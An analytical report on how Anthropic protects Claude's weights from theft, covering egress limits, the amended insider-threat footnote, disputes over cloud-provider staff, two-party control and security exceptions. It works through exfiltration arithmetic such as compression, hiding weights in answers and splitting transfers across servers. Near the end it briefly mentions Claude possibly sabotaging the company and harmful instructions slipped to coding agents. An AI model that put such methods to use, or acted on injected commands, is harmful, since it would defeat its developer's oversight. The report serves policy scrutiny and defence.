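Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre can help protect a leading AI model's weights, because they are so large. In February 2026 Anthropic described its own as "multi-terabyte", and a terabyte is a trillion bytes. If the limit is low enough, copying all of that out takes so long that somebody can notice and stop it. Much of what thieves take from a company's computers is too small for such limits to protect. A list of passwords, for example, can leave in a fraction of a second under any limit that a working business could tolerate.

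Anthropic listed six routes of attack in its activation report. Five concern how an attacker gets in and moves towards the weights, for example through a phished password or a compromised software library. The sixth is getting the data out, which is the last stage of a theft. A good limit on outgoing traffic therefore helps however the attacker got in, even if Anthropic hadn't anticipated the method.

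Anthropic acknowledged that when it released Opus 4, its own limits were still too high to work this well. It called the control "preliminary" and "experimental", and said it expected only "over time" to reach limits "low enough that exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", without giving a date.

### How slow the copying has to be

Anthropic has not published its limits or the exact size of its models, so the times below are illustrative. The last column is for a thief who first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size.

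| Rate of outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes | 1 terabyte, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 40 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.8 days | 83 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 28 days | 14 hours |

Compression is a worry because a thief does not need a perfect copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that a thief could probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter if the thief can retrain the damaged model afterwards. If the developer stores each parameter in 16 bits, this would make the weights 16 times smaller.

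For the control to work, copying the weights must take longer than Anthropic needs to notice the theft and stop it. If Anthropic needs three days, the limit for a one-terabyte model has to be below about 31 megabits a second, or below 2 megabits a second if the thief compresses the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats a limit that lets a thief finish in ten hours as clearly insufficient.

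Anthropic may be able to stop a theft of model weights quickly, but noticing it is likely to take longer. In its announcement, Anthropic said that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights. When contractors misused an API key in 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. That incident did not involve weights, which Anthropic presumably watches more closely than it watched the contractors. Still, two weeks is long enough to copy a terabyte even at 10 megabits a second.

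A limit also has to apply to the combined outgoing data from all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If Anthropic limited each server to one megabit a second, the servers could still send 10 gigabits a second together, or a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

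### The traffic a limit has to let through

A very low limit would disrupt Anthropic's business, which depends on sending data out. Rinberg and colleagues write that companies serving AI models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. In their main example, a company with a one-terabyte model handles about a terabyte of traffic a day. If all of it is outgoing, it averages 93 megabits a second. The limit of 31 megabits a second in the example above would block two thirds of that traffic, while a limit just high enough for all of it would also be high enough to send the whole model out in a day.

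An attacker who used the whole connection would be easy to spot, because customers would stop getting answers. But demand varies, so the company has to set its limit above peak traffic, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. If the limit were 200 megabits a second and traffic averaged 93, an attacker could use the spare 107 to copy a terabyte in about 21 hours without delaying customers. A competent monitoring team ought to notice this, because outgoing traffic would more than double. An attacker who added only 10 megabits a second would need about nine days, but the increase of about 11% could easily be mistaken for a busy week.

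Legitimate outgoing traffic includes more than answers to customers. Putting a new model on a partner's cloud means sending several terabytes of weights there, which looks much like theft on a traffic graph. Training one model in several data centres can be a bigger problem, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, concede that a strict limit may make such training infeasible. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that staff could carry the updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

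### Where the idea came from

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) credits three sources for the idea of limiting outgoing data: Anthropic's activation report; a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research; and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that it had developed its security commitments in consultation with the researchers behind the RAND report, which was then unpublished. It is not public whether Anthropic got the idea of outgoing limits from them.

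Greenblatt's proposal in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* goes further than what Anthropic built. Anthropic limits the rate of outgoing data to gain time for detection, while the most extreme version of Greenblatt's proposal limits the total amount that ever leaves the servers running a model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. If the total is smaller than the weights, a hacker who controls every computer in the building still cannot send them out, and detection hardly matters.

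The scheme works only if a model's useful output over its lifetime is small compared with the model itself. Greenblatt considered a hypothetical future model of 100 terabytes that writes a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the company can compress this output to a tenth of a bit per token, the books take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. At one bit per token, the scheme loses its advantage because the books take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model.

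The usefulness of a limit therefore depends heavily on how far the model's output can be compressed. Greenblatt's method puts a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the limit. The weaker model learns to predict what the stronger one will write, so only corrections to its predictions have to be sent across. In a small experiment with older models, Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token but thought a tenth of a bit unlikely without further measures. His result falls somewhere between the level at which a limit would work easily and the level at which it would not work.

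Greenblatt, who acknowledges not being a security expert, guessed that limiting outgoing data had about a 25% chance of relatively cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even if it couldn't guarantee that.

A limit that is too high to guarantee protection might still help, partly because a thief can rarely use all of the permitted traffic. Most of that traffic is answers to real customers. The thief has to change the wording of those answers to hide weights in them, and customers may notice if the answers get worse. Redwood Research's post also suggests regularly shuffling the order of a model's internal units. This doesn't change the model's behavior, but pieces copied before a shuffle no longer fit pieces copied after it unless the thief works out how to match them up.

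Limits on network traffic can't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, or an intruder from running the model on the company's own machines. Greenblatt acknowledged both problems, but thought the second was considerably less bad than losing the weights, since the company has a chance of noticing the intruder and shutting them out.

### More than Anthropic had promised

Anthropic had not promised this control. The main text of RSP 1.0 commits the company to making theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states, but does not mention limits on outgoing data. Neither the criteria in RSP 2.0 nor the seventeen groups of security measures in Anthropic's October 2024 plan name them. The closest items in the plan are automated detection of access to the weights and regular audits of cloud settings, which might reveal a theft but would not slow it down.

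The idea was already public by then. In October 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommended limits built into the hardware of a data centre's outside connections. These would allow regular backups of the weights but be tight enough for the company to detect and stop an unauthorised copy.

Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for adding a defence that its policy did not require, and for saying openly that the defence was immature. Because the defence was optional, its immaturity did not in itself breach the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic could still meet the standard if its other controls, such as the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, left it "highly protected" without the outgoing limit.

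The immaturity of these limits matters more for defence in depth, because they are meant to work after other controls have failed, "even if an attacker has compromised our systems significantly otherwise". Most of the other controls are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic had the least confidence in this last barrier, so protecting the weights depended heavily on the earlier ones.

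Anthropic said that building the control had already forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, and that this knowledge had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Both claims are plausible, and neither benefit depends on a low limit. Setting a sensible limit requires knowing what normal traffic looks like, and a team that knows this is better placed to recognise a theft.

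But Anthropic gave no evidence of the improvement. It said it ran simulated attacks on its own systems. It could have used one to copy out a dummy file as large as a model and time the security team's response. Publishing the exact time might help an attacker, but Anthropic could have said whether the team reacted before the copy was complete. That would have told outsiders most of what they need to know, with less risk.

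### What changed after May 2025

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the egress limits first in a list of ten notable security controls and no longer called them preliminary. It said they made large-scale theft of the weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This is a weaker claim than the one Anthropic had hoped to make eventually, that undetected theft would be very difficult. Almost any limit makes theft more time-consuming, so the new wording does not show that Anthropic had reached its goal.

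The limits were still on the list six months later. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the egress limits have a caveat. Anthropic also named reasons to expect its task to get harder, including that it was adding computing capacity at several providers whose security was not equally mature. This gives thieves more ways to break in and probably more ways to get data out.

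Research on the problem has begun to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, looked for weights hidden in ordinary answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but a computer can repeat the same random choices if it starts from the same number. A separate, trusted server can therefore recompute an answer and compare it with the one the customer was about to get. Small differences in hardware can cause innocent mismatches, and a thief could hide data only in mismatches that could pass as innocent. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the share of traffic that a thief could use to less than 0.5%. For their one-terabyte model, an undetected theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

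That is a much larger gain than Anthropic could get by halving its limit, and customers would still receive their answers. But it only protects traffic made up of model answers, so weights that leave disguised as a backup would need a different check.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype of this general kind, which runs on its real traffic and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all model output in its internal traffic, and the signatures caught one very rare, harmless fault. Anthropic said the prototype was meant to make sure that nobody has tampered with the answers. It did not say it was using the prototype to look for stolen weights, though a tool that can detect altered answers might also be able to do that.

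A mature limit might go as far as the one Thiergart and colleagues propose in their draft. They call for a cap on outgoing data that is built into the hardware around the computers that hold the weights and matched to the size of the model, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. Several Anthropic employees, including the company's deputy head of information security, contributed to the draft, though contributing did not imply endorsing all of it. In February 2026 Anthropic described its own limits only as "network-level restrictions". If those depend on software settings, an attacker with enough control over the network could raise the limits.

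The draft explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where it is not, the company needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping more of the output inside, for example by removing a model's private reasoning before sending its answer. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default sent customers a summary of the reasoning, according to ai.rud.is, although it does this to make it harder for others to train models on Claude's output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more drastic approach, in which the strongest models give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer.

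### Networks cut off from the internet

In the activation report, Anthropic said that it might eventually have to keep the weights on "airgapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside world and so send no data out. It said that the egress limits were a step in that direction. The step is a practical one because, before a company can disconnect a network, it has to know what every outgoing stream of data is for and find another way to do the same job.

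Anthropic took this up in 2026 as one of its "moonshot" research projects, a mock-up of a highly secure research environment. In May it moved the first phase's deadline from mid-May to the end of September so that it could work on general security improvements first. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

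By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It said it had broadly achieved the substance of the first phase by building prototype environments and running real kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it did not publish that figure. It had not focused on the physical security that such environments would need. It had begun to put some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it gave no date.

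It also did not explain what "isolated" would mean for a model that customers use, which has to receive questions and send back answers. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the network without outside connections is for developing, training and internally using models, not for serving the public. A company could keep an unreleased model there. To sell access over the internet, it would have to keep a copy of the weights on a system with outside connections, and that copy would still need a limit on outgoing data.

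## Which thieves the security standard covered

Anthropic's policy requires it to protect Claude's weights only from the attackers the policy lists, and that list got shorter between 2023 and 2025. After the last cut, eight days before the release of Opus 4, the list no longer included the employees best placed to steal the weights.

### How the list changed

| Text | Hackers, criminals and rival companies | States | Employees |
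|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, September 2023 | Unlikely to succeed, apart from about 10 groups with state-level resources or backing | Unable to steal the weights "without significant expense" | No exclusions |
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Covered, with a similar exception | Covered only for broad, untargeted attacks | Covered, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 | Covered only if they have no access to systems that process weights |
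| Activation report, May 2025 | Covered, except "APT-level" attackers | Covered only for "undifferentiated" attacks | "Basic" insiders only |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | No list of attackers | A goal for the whole industry, once models are far more capable | A goal for the whole industry, once models are far more capable |

A state-compromised insider is an employee who works for a foreign government, willingly or under threat. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled groups that break into a network and stay there, often for months. RSP 2.2 excludes about ten non-state groups that can build new attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about. The activation report excludes every "APT-level" attacker, and Anthropic did not explain the difference. Security companies track far more than ten APTs, although many of them work for states and would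 fall outside the standard anyway.

In 2023 Anthropic made the modest promise that even a state would have to spend heavily to steal the weights. The first big change came a year later, when version 2.0 excluded any state programme that specifically targets the company. In the changelog, Anthropic described this as having "clarified" which attackers the standard covered.

Anthropic reasoned that further tests should confirm the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This is sensible for biological weapons, because CBRN-3 concerns novices and a state with a weapons programme already has experts.

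The reason is weaker for the other kind of model that needs ASL-3 security under RSP 2.2, one that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This threshold is called AI R&D-4. A government trying to build its own advanced AI would have an obvious use for such a model, but Anthropic reserved protection against states for the next threshold, AI R&D-5, at which a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. This did not apply to Opus 4, since Anthropic was still ruling out AI R&D-4 for the more capable Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

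### The amendment of 14 May 2025

The second big change was to a footnote. In October 2024 Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk". In version 2.2 it promised controls against "basic" insider risk only, and it defined the terms by access:

- A basic insider does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access.

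The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access rather than skill. A new engineer who can request an hour on the right machine is a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the finance department is a basic one. The definitions also overlap, since an employee who has no access now but could request it fits both.

Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" on its policy page, but it narrowed the standard from most insider risk to the employees who would find it hardest to steal the weights. The few people with special access, whom the new standard leaves out, account for most of the risk of insider theft. That makes it hard to read the old phrase "most insider risk" as already excluding them, even though Anthropic had never promised to stop every insider.

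Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. The "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. At AI R&D-4, the main danger is that AI systems will sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft of the weights.

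Anthropic is probably right that jailbreaks are more likely than thefts, but a jailbreak does less lasting damage because Anthropic can retrain its classifiers to block it. If an employee put the weights on a file-sharing site, Anthropic could never withdraw them. The small number of potential thieves makes a leak less likely but does not limit how many people could use the leaked weights. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that stolen weights could give attackers "the kind of persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model depends on.

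Two facts count in Anthropic's favour. A model whose weights fill several terabytes needs expensive hardware, so a lone novice could not use a downloaded copy unless somebody else hosted it. An employee who leaked the weights would also risk going to prison and losing a very well-paid job.

### Ryan Greenblatt's criticism

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it. He welcomed the new protections and gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes, but he doubted that this change was minor.

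Greenblatt's main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the amendment excluded. Anthropic had not explained what it meant by systems that "process model weights". He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. His objection is hard to answer because Anthropic's argument depends on the number being small, and Anthropic did not publish it.

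Greenblatt also worried about outsiders. Anthropic still had to be "highly protected" against criminal gangs, which often get into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic no longer had to stop an engineer with access to the weights from stealing them, he doubted that it could stop a gang that had taken over the engineer's account.

Strictly, the amendment still requires Anthropic to defend against a criminal using a stolen account, because that criminal is not an insider. In practice, the controls against the two overlap heavily, so a company that can stop someone from misusing an engineer's account already has much of what it needs to stop the engineer. The amendment removes the duty to deal with the advantages only a real employee has, such as a genuine security key, a believable reason for a request and colleagues who trust them.

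The timing made Greenblatt suspect something more serious, that Anthropic may have been breaking its own policy. The policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic finds that it cannot rule out needing it. If Anthropic's controls met the new wording but not the old, the violation could have lasted from that finding until 14 May.

Greenblatt offered some innocent explanations himself. Anthropic might have met the old standard for a while with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. RSP 2.2 allows such measures if they give the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. Or a late security review might have found a weakness that Anthropic covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy. It is also possible that staff preparing to certify compliance read the old footnote closely, perhaps for the first time,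 and noticed how vague it was.

Anthropic had been preparing its ASL-3 measures since at least September 2023, and its October 2024 plan said that many of the security measures were already in place. If its controls had comfortably met the October 2024 wording, Anthropic would have had little reason to change that wording in the week before the release. The dates justify the suspicion but do not prove a breach, and Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered Greenblatt on this point.

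His last objection was that models just above the AI R&D-4 threshold could considerably speed up AI research by whoever stole them, yet the policy required only ASL-3 security until a model reached the much higher AI R&D-5 threshold. He had some sympathy for the view that theft matters little at CBRN-3, and he did not think a temporary weakness around Opus 4 was a very big deal. He was more worried about the precedent and about how much outsiders had to take on trust.

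### How two-party control works

Excluding an attacker from the standard does not mean that Anthropic leaves the door open. Its main defence against employees with access is two-party control, which it listed among the key new measures for ASL-3. An employee who needs the weights has to go through four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key, a small device that a remote hacker cannot copy as easily as a password.
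2. They give a written or recorded reason for needing access.
3. A second person approves the request at the time it is made.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

Restricting access to the weights is a strong defence against hackers. Most accounts have no access most of the time, so taking over one account is rarely enough to steal the weights. The security team also has fewer accounts to watch closely.

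The approval requirement also offers some protection against the excluded insiders. A dishonest engineer has to deceive or recruit a colleague and leaves a record with a name and a stated reason, which should discourage most people. But an engineer whose job involves the weights can give a good reason for a request while intending to do something else, and Anthropic has not said whether anyone checks what the employee does after approval. Colleagues who approve dozens of routine requests a week may also stop reading them carefully.

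The length of the access period also matters, and Anthropic has not published it. In eight hours at 100 megabits a second, a thief could send out about a third of a one-terabyte model. Three such sessions would be enough for the whole model, unless the limits on outgoing data or the people monitoring them stopped the transfer.

An engineer could also bypass the approval system by changing the software that enforces it. Anthropic addressed this with stricter rules for code that handles the weights or security. Some changes need extra reviewers, designated teams own the most sensitive parts, and every change carries a digital signature. Claude helps review routine changes.

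The "managed interfaces" that Anthropic promised in RSP 1.0 differ from two-party control, which limits who gets access and for how long. A managed interface limits what people can do once they have access. For example, it might let a researcher run or train a model without being able to copy its weights. A company needs both safeguards to stop theft by an insider whose access request is legitimate.

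Anthropic's October 2024 plan called for research tools that work "without direct access to model weights", and for an end to persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. The second part closely matches the two-party control that Anthropic described in May 2025, including the security key and the stated reason. The activation report doesn't describe the research tools in comparable detail. Anthropic may well have built them, since it described only selected measures, but readers would most want to know about these tools after the amendment.

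A stricter version of two-party control would have a randomly chosen colleague inspect every command before it ran. That would make theft by one person acting alone very difficult, but it would also slow research badly, which is presumably why Anthropic did not promise it.

In its announcement on 22 May, Anthropic said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". In the amended footnote, it had also committed to strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher security levels. Neither text gives a deadline or a measure of success. Anthropic evidently still saw the excluded employees as a possible threat, but it had decided that stopping them was no longer a condition for releasing the model.

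### The people who run the data centres

Six months later, a dispute about a different group of people showed how unclear the amendment was. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit in those companies' data centres. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its policy. The argument in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) has four steps:

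1. RSP 2.2 lists "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers Anthropic must be highly protected against, and makes no exception for its own suppliers.
2. Claude is available in many of the cloud companies' regions, which suggests that the weights are in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. They could alter the access logs or redirect network traffic.
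4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine.

For the last step, Habryka pointed to a paper Anthropic itself had published on running models confidentially. The paper describes what a data centre would need to resist such an attack, and he thought most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. According to the activation report, partners must use controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including protections against insider threats. Such controls can catch a dishonest technician but are less useful against the partner's own management, which runs them.

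Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote instead that the May amendment put the scenario outside the policy. On this reading, people at the cloud companies counted as insiders. When Habryka objected that an insider is someone who works for Anthropic, Karnofsky cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that he thought supported the broader meaning. He acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one.

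The policy's wording supports Habryka's reading. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the amendment in the changelog by citing the small number of "employees" who could steal the weights. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was idiosyncratic.

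Habryka and Karnofsky then discussed how many people the amendment excludes. Habryka had pictured 50 to 100, but thought it might be 2,000 to 3,000 on the broader reading. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean only people with such access. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to *systems* that process the weights, which is a much looser test. Karnofsky replied that he had asked around and was still not sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

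Neither reading of the amendment gives Anthropic everything it needs. If the amendment excludes everyone with access to the systems, it may well exclude data-centre staff, but the excluded group is then too large for the argument that only a few people could steal the weights. If it excludes only people with authorised access, the group is small enough for that argument, but Anthropic then has to be highly protected against the technicians and managers who can reach the machines without authorisation.

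Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met the standard for partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

Another participant defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own staff cannot reach customers' data, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Both points can be true, because a system that gives its operators no built-in access can still fail against a team with physical possession of the machine and plenty of time.

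Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. One critic thought even 6% was absurdly high, since the executives would be risking prison and the company's market value. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for less. Amazon and Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a theft would have damaged their own holdings.

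Even a successful theft of this kind would have done little to spread biological weapons. A software company that stole Claude would want to copy its methods and would have good reason to keep the weights secret, so Karnofsky has the stronger argument about danger. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and he had long thought its security promises unrealistically ambitious. But Anthropic had promised protection against kinds of attacker, regardless of how likely each was to try. Habryka suggested that it write an explicit exception for the big cloud companies or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for the next version to clarify or revise the point.

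### Insiders and states in later policies

In the next version, RSP 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but dropped the list of attackers those controls have to stop. It therefore no longer claims to protect the weights from data-centre managers.

For models at roughly the CBRN-3 level, Anthropic now recommends that developers take precautions against "opportunistic" theft. Karnofsky had similarly thought, in the LessWrong exchange, that it would be enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-2 Security Standard, which Anthropic had said might no longer be enough for Opus 4, uses almost the same words. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which RSP 2.2 names as guidance to follow where appropriate, is more demanding. The third of its five security levels is meant to reduce the risk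 from insiders, such as company employees.

Anthropic wants much stronger security for more powerful models. Once AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, it wants developers to show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone, including the chief executive. Developers would also need to protect their weights from the most capable states, with security roughly at RAND's fourth level. Rival companies that had accepted a credible safety regime would not count as threats to each other's weights, which would address Habryka's scenario differently.

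These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It has a narrower plan to collect records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. This would help with the weakness in two-party control by checking what people do after their requests are approved, though it would be better at detecting theft than preventing it.

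The change in the policy's force matters at least as much as the change in its scope. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. That is a little harsh, since RSP 3.0 also provides for outside reviewers in some cases. But Anthropic had struggled to keep even a footnote on insider theft stable, and a general argument on the subject will be harder still for outsiders to check.

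Anthropic's risk reports have not filled the gap. The Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes cases that depend on people deliberately doing harm. It includes a section on the security of the model's weights, but the report is not about theft by employees.

Outside attackers have been getting stronger. RSP 2.2 treated the ability to build attacks from unknown software flaws as something only about ten non-state groups had, and said Anthropic was already watching for models that could find such flaws themselves. By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, AI's growing skill at hacking was the biggest cause of changes in Anthropic's Risk Report, including changes to its appendix on weight security. An ordinary criminal gang with a capable model may now be able to carry out attacks that Anthropic, in 2025, expected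 only from groups the standard excluded. The standard would still have covered that gang, so Anthropic would have needed much better security just to keep the promise it made in May 2025.

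## Exceptions, staffing and audits in the security programme

The security chapter of Anthropic's activation report ends with a list of five things the company was still improving. The first was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some of the controls protecting Claude's weights had gaps when Opus 4 came out. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were or what they covered, and does not appear to have said so since.

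### What exceptions do to a count of controls

An exception is a decision to let a person, machine or system work without a control that would otherwise apply. A researcher may need a program that nobody has approved yet, or an old server may be unable to run the company's monitoring software. Security teams normally record the reason and set an end date. A bypass is a way around a control. Companies build some on purpose, so that an engineer can repair a system at night when nobody is available to approve the access, and discover others by accident. The software setting that kept the biology classifiers off on the contractor platforms for eleven months worked as a bypass, though it bypassed a misuse safeguard rather than a security control.

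Every large company has exceptions to its security controls, and RSP 2.2 does not forbid them. But they make it hard to learn much from Anthropic's statement that it had put in place more than 100 new controls. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and three controls, each of which exempts 5% of the machines. If the exemptions fall at random, a given machine has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being exempt from all three, so there is probably no such machine. If the same machines are exempt each time, 50 machines have none of the three protections. The second case is more realistic, because exceptions tend to collect on old systems and on research systems with unusual needs. At an AI company, some of those research systems are likely to hold model weights.

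The other four items on the list concern how well Anthropic could see and fix such problems. It wanted:

- better visibility of the figures that show whether staff resolve exceptions on time
- less time between a risk's appearance, its discovery and its treatment
- more automation, both in applying safeguards and in checking compliance with them
- more frequent work with outside experts on risk assessment, audits and penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack the company's systems

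It set no targets or dates for any of this.

Anthropic was right to separate finding security flaws from addressing them. According to The Next Web, the flaw behind the contractors' API key had been open for weeks when Anthropic learned of it, and Anthropic closed it the same day. Faster repairs would therefore have made almost no difference.

### The 2024 plan beside the 2025 report

The table compares the seventeen groups of security measures in Anthropic's October 2024 plan with what the company described seven months later. "Weaker" means Anthropic described something similar but left out or softened a demanding part of the plan. Some of these classifications are debatable.

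| Planned in October 2024 | Described in May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several clearance levels, data classification and an insider threat programme | Access by role, with the fewest necessary permissions | Weaker |
| Research tools without direct access to weights | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| A comprehensive inventory of software | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| Scanning of outside software packages | Scanning and verification of packages | Reported |
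| Records of where each piece of built software came from | Signed builds, using the industry framework the plan had named | Reported |
| Only approved software on every staff device | Allowlisting that helps block "less sophisticated malware" | Weaker |
| Automatic updates, with restricted access for devices that fall behind | Monitoring of device health | Weaker |
| Staff hardware from vetted manufacturers | Hardware from a restricted list of vetted vendors | Reported |
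| An Executive Risk Council to oversee security | Nothing | Not mentioned |
| Temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval | Two-party control | Reported |
| All new production infrastructure defined in code, with security review of changes | Security review of changes | Weaker |
| Standards for cloud settings and regular audits of them | Standards for settings | Weaker |
| Simulated attacks by outside and in-house experts | Simulated attacks and outside penetration testers | Reported |
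| Central storage and analysis of security logs | Central logging with automated analysis | Reported |
| Manual and automated monitoring of access to weights | Monitoring of access, called "a key task", with no detail on methods | Weaker |
| Decoys for intruders, including fake weights | Decoys | Reported |
| Sweeps for listening devices and simulated break-ins | Layered office security, monitoring and guest management | Weaker |

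Seven of the seventeen groups reappear nearly unchanged, seven reappear in weaker terms, and three are missing. Anthropic said it was describing only selected measures, so the missing ones may well have existed. For example, RSP 2.2 refers to "regular-clearance staff", which suggests Anthropic had clearance levels even though it left them out of the report.

The omissions are still informative because many of the missing words specified how widely a measure would apply. The plan called for approved software on "every endpoint" and for "all new production infrastructure" to follow one method. Such words leave no room for exceptions, and the May 2025 descriptions mostly omit them. Such wording remains mainly in the description of two-party control, which Anthropic applied to "any employee" who needed the weights. Lack of space could explain some of the omissions, but leaving out "every" saves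 little space.

Oddly, the report does not mention the Executive Risk Council. Attackers would gain little from knowing that a committee of executives reviews the security programme, and readers who learn of unresolved exceptions would want to know who was responsible for them.

### Software on staff devices

An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop can try to use whatever access the employee has. Anthropic planned to stop this partly by letting only approved programs run. Such an allowlist should block even new malware, which ordinary antivirus software can miss because it blocks only programs it recognises as harmful.

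In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run. It said that this, together with detection software that monitors devices for suspicious behaviour, blocked "less sophisticated malware". This claim is surprisingly modest, because a complete allowlist should stop any unapproved program, however sophisticated.

Anthropic may simply have been honest about the limits of the method. Attackers can work through programs that are already on the list. Programmers need tools such as Python, and an approved copy of Python will normally run any script, harmful or not. The allowlist may also not have covered every device yet, or many employees may have had exceptions. Anthropic gave no figures that would show which explanation is right.

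By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the control in stronger terms, saying that only pre-approved software could run on employee devices and that this could block malware however it arrived. That is close to the original plan and probably reflects real progress on coverage, but it does not solve the problem with scripts.

The growing use of AI agents makes that problem worse. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic said that a majority of staff using Claude Code, its programming agent, automatically approved the agent's code changes and simple commands. Staff reviewed many other commands, but Anthropic thought this review was weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, because nearly everything staff saw was harmless. Anthropic was discussing whether Claude itself might sabotage the company, but the same habits would help an outsider who slipped harmful instructions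 to the agent. The agent runs its commands through programs the allowlist already permits.

### The share of staff working on security

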